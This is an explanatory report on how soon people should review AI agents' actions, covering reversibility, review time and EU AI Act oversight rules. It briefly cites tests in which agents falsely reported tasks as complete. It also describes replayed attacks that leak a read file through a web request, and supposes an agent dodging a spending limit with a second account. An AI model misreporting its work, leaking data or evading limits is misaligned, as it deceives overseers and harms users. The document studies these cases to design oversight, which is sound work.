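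Understanding a situation can take longer than the fastest of these responses. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants placed the other cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgement of the cars' relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds may therefore change lanes without knowing how fast the car behind her is approaching.

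For AI agents, the equivalent distinction is between stopping the agent and finishing its work. A developer can stop a coding agent in a second, but to take over a half-finished database migration, she has to find out which tables the agent has changed, which could take an hour. Gaube and colleagues likewise say that a safe handover requires the person to be sufficiently aware of the situation. Live supervision is therefore much easier to rely on when stopping the system leaves it in a safe state, which is often true of a coding agent but not of a car on a motorway.

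### What late reviewers know

People who review a decision after it takes effect often know the outcome, which can bias their judgement. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

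Someone who reviews an AI system's actions after they take effect could make the same mistake. Suppose an agent pays two invoices without checking the bank details, and one payment reaches the supplier while the other goes to a fraudster. A reviewer who knows where the money went may blame the agent for the payment to the fraudster and never question the other, although the agent made the same error both times.

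Hiding the outcome altogether would be a mistake, because the outcome may be the only sign that something needs repair. A reviewer could first judge the decision on the information the agent had, then see what happened and judge again. The first judgement would be more useful for improving the agent, and the second for helping whoever lost money.

Late reviewers can also lose context, since a log of the agent's actions may leave out a phone call that explained why the user wanted them. But these reviewers can have a fuller record and compare cases. Someone who reads 50 refund decisions together may notice that the agent refuses customers who write in Spanish, a pattern they couldn't see in any single decision.

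The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* had some of these advantages and problems. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymised records of 159 students' chats with an AI assistant. The 2,493 interactions were far too many to review live, so each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week and skipped most of the others.

The researchers used workshops, weekly meetings and questionnaires to learn what the work was like for the tutors. They didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, whether the tutors would have caught more during the chats, or whether students learned better as a result. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and one called it "boring". They also couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once, about two months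 into the course.

After two months, the tutors got a filter that let them choose which chats to read, for example by length. Most liked it because they could concentrate on the more interesting chats. But a university that wanted to know the assistant's error rate would still need to have some chats picked at random for review.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One noticed that he saw a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. More time per chat wouldn't have settled how the assistant should behave, and until somebody decided that, no experiment could have measured what share of mistakes the tutors caught.

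### Delay is not the same as time to think

How soon a review starts and how long the reviewer has are separate choices. A developer may study a plan for half an hour before anything takes effect, while an auditor may read a month-old decision in ten seconds because 500 others are waiting.

Delay alone doesn't give reviewers more time for each output. Suppose two people have 16 working hours a day between them to review 480 outputs, or two minutes for each. If they start a week late, they still have two minutes, because another 480 outputs arrive every day. Delay lets them spread the work from a busy afternoon over quieter hours, but they can spend much longer on each output only if they review fewer.

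Reviewing fewer outputs more carefully may catch fewer errors overall. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers catch 40% of errors when they spend two minutes on each output and 80% when they spend ten. Reading everything quickly would catch 40% of all errors, while reading a random fifth carefully, which takes the same time, would catch only 16%. If software could select a fifth that contained 60% of the errors, careful reading would catch 48%, slightly more than quick reading. A high catch rate among the outputs an auditor reads can therefore be misleading.

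The effect of when people can use AI may reverse when they have more time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) ran an experiment in which 393 people read seven documents about a polluted town and wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's proposal. They gave participants 10 or 30 minutes and let them use a chatbot in the first third of that time, throughout, in the last third or never.

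| Chatbot available | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, early access was better than late access. With 30 minutes, late access had the higher average. That gap was not statistically significant, but the overall reversal was. This shows that findings about timing from a study that gave everyone 10 minutes could be wrong for people with 30. Because the task was writing, the experiment doesn't show when people should review AI outputs.

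Existing comparisons of early and late review usually change several other things along with the delay.

| What changes | Typical early review | Typical late review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Seconds for a command | Minutes or hours for an incident |
| Workload | Every action, as it comes | A sample, or flagged cases |
| Information | What the AI proposes to do | Logs, complaints and results |
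| Power to change the result | The reviewer can prevent it | The reviewer can repair some of it |

Each of these could affect how well someone judges. A reviewer who can prevent harm may concentrate harder than one who is writing a report about it. Even time and expertise together don't guarantee a good result. The doctors who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses had both and seldom improved them.

The age of a record may matter little if nothing else changes. Someone new to the case sees the same text whether they read the log after an hour or after a week. Delay can affect judgement if the reviewer has forgotten background they once knew, if new information has arrived, or if the reviewer has less power to change the result. A useful experiment would have to control these three factors separately.

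### A possible experiment

Participants could play the manager of a small online shop. Each would read about the shop's customers and policies and then give an AI agent 20 tasks, such as granting refunds and answering complaints. The researchers would prepare the agent's outputs in advance and plant a serious error in each of four.

The participants would then be randomly assigned to one of four groups, all reviewing the same outputs. Two groups would review them before they took effect and two a week after. In each pair, one group would have one minute per output and the other would have four. Everyone would see the same records, earn the same bonus for correct decisions and be able to reverse any action completely. The one-minute groups would do unrelated work between reviews so that all sessions were the same length. A fifth group would review the outputs a week after they took effect,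 with four minutes for each, and would also see what had happened to each customer.

All participants would have to attend two sessions a week apart, even those who reviewed everything in the first. Otherwise, less committed participants would drop out only from the late groups, and late reviewers would look more careful than they were.

The main outcome would be the catch rate. The researchers should also measure how many correct outputs reviewers rejected, whether the reviewers' corrections solved the problem, and how long the reviews took. The researchers could then put the catch rates into the cost model. If late reviewers caught 60% of errors and early reviewers caught 50%, late review would prevent more harm only if more than five-sixths of the loss was still recoverable by then.

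To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need this many independent errors per group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1², or about 385.

Four decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some people are more careful than others. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the researchers need 1.6 times as many errors (1 + 3 × 0.2). That makes about 615 errors, or roughly 155 people, per group. To test whether the effect of delay differs by ten percentage points between the one-minute and four-minute groups, they would need twice as many people in each of the four main groups. With 155 in the fifth group, the total would be about 1,400, somewhat more than the 1,053 testers Anthropic hired.

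Catch rates would probably be higher than in real work, because one output in five would contain an error. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, a point that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) attributes to work by Kumar and colleagues. Comparing the groups could still be informative if these problems affected all of them about equally.

If errors occurred naturally in one output per hundred, each group would need around 61,500 reviews to include the same 615 errors. At a minute each, that is more than 1,000 hours per group. This would be expensive in a laboratory, but a company that already reviews thousands of outputs a day could collect the data during normal operations. It could choose outputs that are easy to reverse, randomly assign each to be reviewed before it takes effect, an hour afterward or the next day, and give reviewers the same time for each. A second team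 would have to re-examine a random sample from every group, since otherwise the company would count only the errors somebody had already caught.

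## Which harms can wait for review

Suppose a hotel's AI agent cancels a guest's booking by mistake. If a clerk notices within the hour and the room is still free, she can restore the booking and the guest is unaffected. By evening someone else may have taken the room, in which case the hotel can only compensate the guest, perhaps by paying for a room elsewhere. If nobody notices until the guest has spent the night at the station, the hotel can refund him, but the review then mainly helps to stop the agent from cancelling other bookings.

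People call all of these "correction", though they leave the guest in very different positions. To decide how long review of a particular action can wait, it helps to ask:

- Can someone restore the earlier state?
- If not, can someone make the victim whole?
- Will the harm spread before anyone discovers it?
- Will anyone notice it at all?
- Do many small errors add up to a large one?

### Restoring the earlier state

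Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an AI agent's action exactly. First, there must be a full record of the earlier state. A log showing that an agent changed a customer's address is not enough unless it also contains the old address. Second, whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to restore the earlier state without anyone else's help. Third, nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change.

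One scheme sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions before they run, also has a category for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds. A flight booking with free cancellation for 24 hours would be an example.

Restoring the earlier state can destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's change in all four versions of the test. Software that removed only the agent's edit worked in all four, but when the colleague had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Undoing an action therefore tends to get harder the longer review waits, even with a perfect backup.

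Undo commands can also fail to restore everything. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a widely used version control program, lost some information if a merge was in progress. A company should test its undo procedures before it relies on them.

Agents seem to take irreversible actions rarely, though many of their tools allow them. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 115 of 536 tools that agents can use (21.5%) irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the irreversible share of nearly a million actions at only 0.8%. The two figures are compatible because agents read files and edit code far more often than they send emails. If 0.8% is right, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt someone for one action in 125, which would greatly reduce approval fatigue.

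It is hard to tell which action that is. Anthropic had Claude classify each action without seeing the rest of the session. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, his ratings matched the original labels for only 75 and were more severe for 67. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count incidental effects, such as a notification that goes out when a file changes.

### Compensation, spread and accumulation

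Money can almost fully compensate someone for losing $50, but not for losing a kidney. Even when money would help, someone has to identify the victims and be willing to pay them. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, therefore classes an action as irreversible if compensation is possible but prohibitively expensive. For example, few companies would write to 40 million people to correct a false statement, even though they could.

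Harm can spread through ordinary record-keeping as well as through viral posts. Suppose a bank's AI wrongly adds a customer to a shared list of suspected fraudsters, and ten other banks copy the entry overnight. The first bank can delete its own record the next morning, but the customer may still be unable to open an account anywhere else.

Some victims never find out that anything went wrong. A customer who is charged twice will probably complain, but a job applicant whom an AI wrongly rejects has no way of knowing that she was the best candidate. An organisation that waits for complaints will miss this kind of error. It can't rely on the agent's own account either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. If an error usually takes 45 days to surface, a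 30-day correction window will close before most cases are found.

Small errors can add up to a serious loss. If an AI system underpays 50,000 benefit claimants by $2 a week, the agency will owe them $5.2 million after a year. It can repay most of that, but by then some claimants will have died or gone without heating. The timing of review should depend on how fast the total loss grows as well as on the size of each error.

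Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. An agent that reads a private file and then opens a web page may be leaking the file's contents in the page request. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks on agents and compared two approval rules. Requiring approval before changes would have paused 18 of the 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Also requiring approval before outgoing requests once the agent had read data would have paused all 29, with only nine extra prompts in 1,209 harmless sessions. The replay couldn't show whether a person would then have refused.

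### Ten actions compared

The table applies these questions to actions from medicine, content moderation, coding and trading. The third column shows whether the correction window is based on data or judgement. The entries in the last two columns are all judgements, based on the assumption that an error would matter.

| Action, if mistaken | Correction window | Basis for the window | What remains after correction | Latest defensible review |
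|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing an unneeded vitamin | Weeks | Judgement | Some wasted tablets | Within the month |
| Renewing a blood thinner | Until the patient collects it | Judgement | Any bleeding that has begun | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Reporting a stroke scan as normal | About 4.5 hours from the first symptoms, for clot-dissolving drugs | Data: treatment limit | Brain damage from the delay | Within minutes, without holding back the report |
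| Leaving up a harmful Facebook post | Half of the engagement comes within 3 hours | Data: one large study | What people saw and saved | Within an hour or two |
| Broadcasting an attack live | 6 minutes | Data: one case | Copies | During the broadcast |
| Removing a lawful Facebook post | Half of the audience is lost within 3 hours | Data: inferred from the same study | The lost audience | The same day, or sooner before a vote |
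| Emailing a customer | None once the customer has read it | Judgement | What the customer now knows | Before sending |
| Deleting old records | 30 days, if backups last that long | The company's own setting | Changes since the last backup | Within a week, if the agent can't reach the backups |
| Sending runaway share orders | Seconds to minutes | Data: two firms | The trading loss | Automatic limits before each order; a person is too slow |
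| Buying the wrong share in normal amounts | Hours to days | Judgement | Price changes and fees | The same afternoon |

The windows based on data may not apply to other cases, such as YouTube videos, which attract their audience more slowly than Facebook posts. The window for a blood thinner also varies with the patient's health and other medicines.

Reversibility is also a poor guide to how serious an error is. An agent can't unsend an email reminding a patient of a dental appointment, but nobody needs to approve it first. A hospital can restore its computer network after an agent shuts it down, but patients may die in the meantime.

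### The value of keeping options open

In 1974, two papers gave an economic reason to put off irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a natural area if its future value is uncertain. If people expect to learn more, comparing only the average costs and benefits of acting now leaves out the value of still having a choice later. Claude Henry made a similar argument in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

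The same reasoning applies to an agent that proposes to delete old customer records. Suppose storing them costs $12,000 for the year, including $1,000 for the first month. There is a 10% chance that the tax office will ask for the records, and not having them would then cost the company $100,000. The company will know after a month whether it needs them. Compared with keeping the records all year, the expected gains are:

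- delete now: 12,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 = $2,000
- wait a month, then delete them only if the tax office doesn't need them: 0.9 × 11,000 = $9,900

If the company considers only deleting the records now or keeping them all year, it will delete them. But waiting a month is worth $7,900 more than deleting them now.

Waiting is valuable here only because the company learns something. If it waited a month, learned nothing and then deleted the records, its expected gain would be $1,000, less than if it had deleted them at once. The information adds $8,900, an amount economists call the *quasi-option value*.

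A careless reviewer loses most of that value. If she recognises only a share *d* of the cases in which the company needs the records, the expected gain from waiting is 1,000 + 8,900 × *d*. Waiting is better than immediate deletion only if *d* is above about 11%. The people in Anthropic's test of permission prompts refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which would put them just above that threshold.

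### When waiting does the damage

In the storage example, the company can still delete the records later. But in emergency care, waiting can itself do permanent harm. Suppose an AI system flags 1,000 patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and half of them have it. Suppose also that waiting an hour for a doctor raises the risk of death by one percentage point for patients with sepsis, and that an unnecessary dose of antibiotics kills one patient in 10,000. With these invented numbers, waiting would cause about five deaths, while treating everyone immediately would cause about 0.05 deaths among the 500 patients who don't have sepsis.

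The true figures may be less lopsided, and unnecessary antibiotics also encourage resistant bacteria, another small harm that adds up. But neither choice is fully reversible, so the option-value argument isn't automatically a reason to wait, and the hospital has to compare the harm from each choice.

A hospital may be able to split the decision so that the urgent step goes ahead at once and the rest of the treatment still gets a proper review. A nurse could give the first dose under rules that doctors have set in advance, and a doctor could review the case before the next dose is due.

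Nannini and colleagues say that designers of human oversight should document the consequences of *not* performing an action, including how urgent it is. This is useful because a system that holds an action for approval can look safe when its designers have considered only what happens if the action goes ahead.

### Ways to gain time

Designers can often lengthen the correction window instead of asking reviewers to hurry. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, observe that two sets of tools may seem to let an agent do the same things but differ greatly in how easily people can audit or reverse its actions. Somebody usually has to spend money or time to make actions easier to reverse.

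An email program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that the user can cancel them, but recipients then wait longer for every message. If an agent sends a supplier three messages in one negotiation, the holds add half an hour. The hold is useless if nobody checks the outbox.

Software can keep deleted files in a folder for 30 days so that people can recover them. The company pays for the storage, and an agent that deletes 50 gigabytes a day will fill 1.5 terabytes in that time. The delay may also harm people whose data ought to be gone, such as a customer who has asked a company to erase her medical records.

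A related method is to save the earlier state just before each change. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, this can make a change restorable, but the action keeps its stricter class if the software can't confirm that it has a saved copy. In their replay, only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions.

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a few users first. Suppose 100,000 people use a service once a day and a new version fails once in 1,000 uses. If 1% of users get it first, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. About three failures would occur over those three days, compared with 300 if everyone had the new version. This approach only helps if someone notices the failures, and it exposes the early users to the risk while everyone else waits longer for any improvement.

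Spending limits slow losses. If an agent can spend at most $500 a day and the company can tolerate a loss of $10,000, a reviewer has 20 days to notice a problem. The limit also inconveniences staff who need to make a legitimate $800 purchase and whoever has to approve exceptions. Designers should also make sure the agent can't get round the limit by opening a second account.

Nannini and colleagues propose that when one step awaits approval, the system should hold only the steps that depend on it. An agent organising a conference, for example, might be waiting for approval of a €20,000 venue contract. Meanwhile, it would hold the page giving directions to the venue but could keep drafting the programme and comparing caterers. Once the contract is approved, the agent would check the dependent steps again before carrying them out, since circumstances may have changed.

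This reduces the cost of waiting (*w* in the cost model), which makes early review easier to justify. But engineers have to map the dependencies correctly. If the agent sends out invitations because the map doesn't show that the date depends on the venue, holding the contract won't prevent the mistake. And if the manager rejects the whole conference, the work done in the meantime is wasted.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

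The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in hiring, credit assessment and many medical devices. Most coding agents and ordinary content moderation are outside this group, and trading is currently outside it too.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The system must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse its outputs, and stop it safely.

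The article sets no deadline for review. It expressly requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

These duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. For stand-alone uses such as employment and credit, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is now August 2, 2028.

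High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027, never redesign it, and never have to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), a company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human approver. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The law firm Arthur Cox explains that oversight is instead one of the conditions a high-risk system must meet. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.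 The Commission still has to publish guidelines on the high-risk requirements.

Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing afterwards is not enough for some irreversible actions, such as emailing outsiders, making payments, changing live databases and deploying code. They say the system needs real-time controls if the provider's risk assessment finds that the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These controls could include a confirmation prompt, an undo function or adjustable limits on what the agent may do alone.

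The paper doesn't claim that Article 14 requires prior approval for every irreversible action, and says explicitly that an action with an acceptable remaining risk doesn't need it. This reading fits the article, which says that oversight must suit the risks and the system's autonomy. But the paper's examples of irreversible actions are too broad to use as a checklist, because a company can often restore a database or replace faulty code, so a provider would have to judge each action in its setting.

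### Whether a nominal approver is enough

It is less clear whether a person who approves everything without thinking satisfies Article 14. A provider could argue that she does, because the article mainly governs how companies design high-risk systems and requires the system to *enable* people to understand and override it. If the provider has supplied clear information, training instructions and a working "reject" button, it may have complied even if its customer's employee never presses the button.

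Baum and Laux do not consider such an employee an overseer, and they support this view by comparing two laws. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". They say its wording could allow even a perfunctory human step to satisfy the rule, whereas the AI Act's test is whether the overseer was effective. They conclude that a well-prepared person who watches a system and can intervene may offer better protection than one who must approve every decision.

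Nannini and colleagues also think a well-designed button is not enough. They hold that Article 14 requires effective oversight during use, and that providers need records of who decided what and why. However, they count confirmation prompts as a form of oversight. Baum and Laux see a person whose approval the system needs as part of the process in that role, rather than its overseer, although the same person can do both jobs. They warn that combining the roles invites automation bias and suggest that an independent colleague review the overall pattern of decisions.

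The stricter view of nominal approvers is more convincing. The word "effectively" would mean little if a reflexive click were enough, and it would be inconsistent for a law to warn about automation bias but accept automatic approval as adequate. Data Protection Report notes that companies using high-risk systems also have their own duty to assign competent people to oversee those systems. But a court might still accept the provider's argument and hold only the customer responsible.

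The approver may take the blame instead. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, likewise argues that the overseer "needs a real job".

Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, but a company could plant errors and measure what share its staff catch. If they approved nearly all of the planted errors, the company would have trouble calling its oversight effective, and the staff would have evidence that the fault lay in the process rather than in one careless approval.
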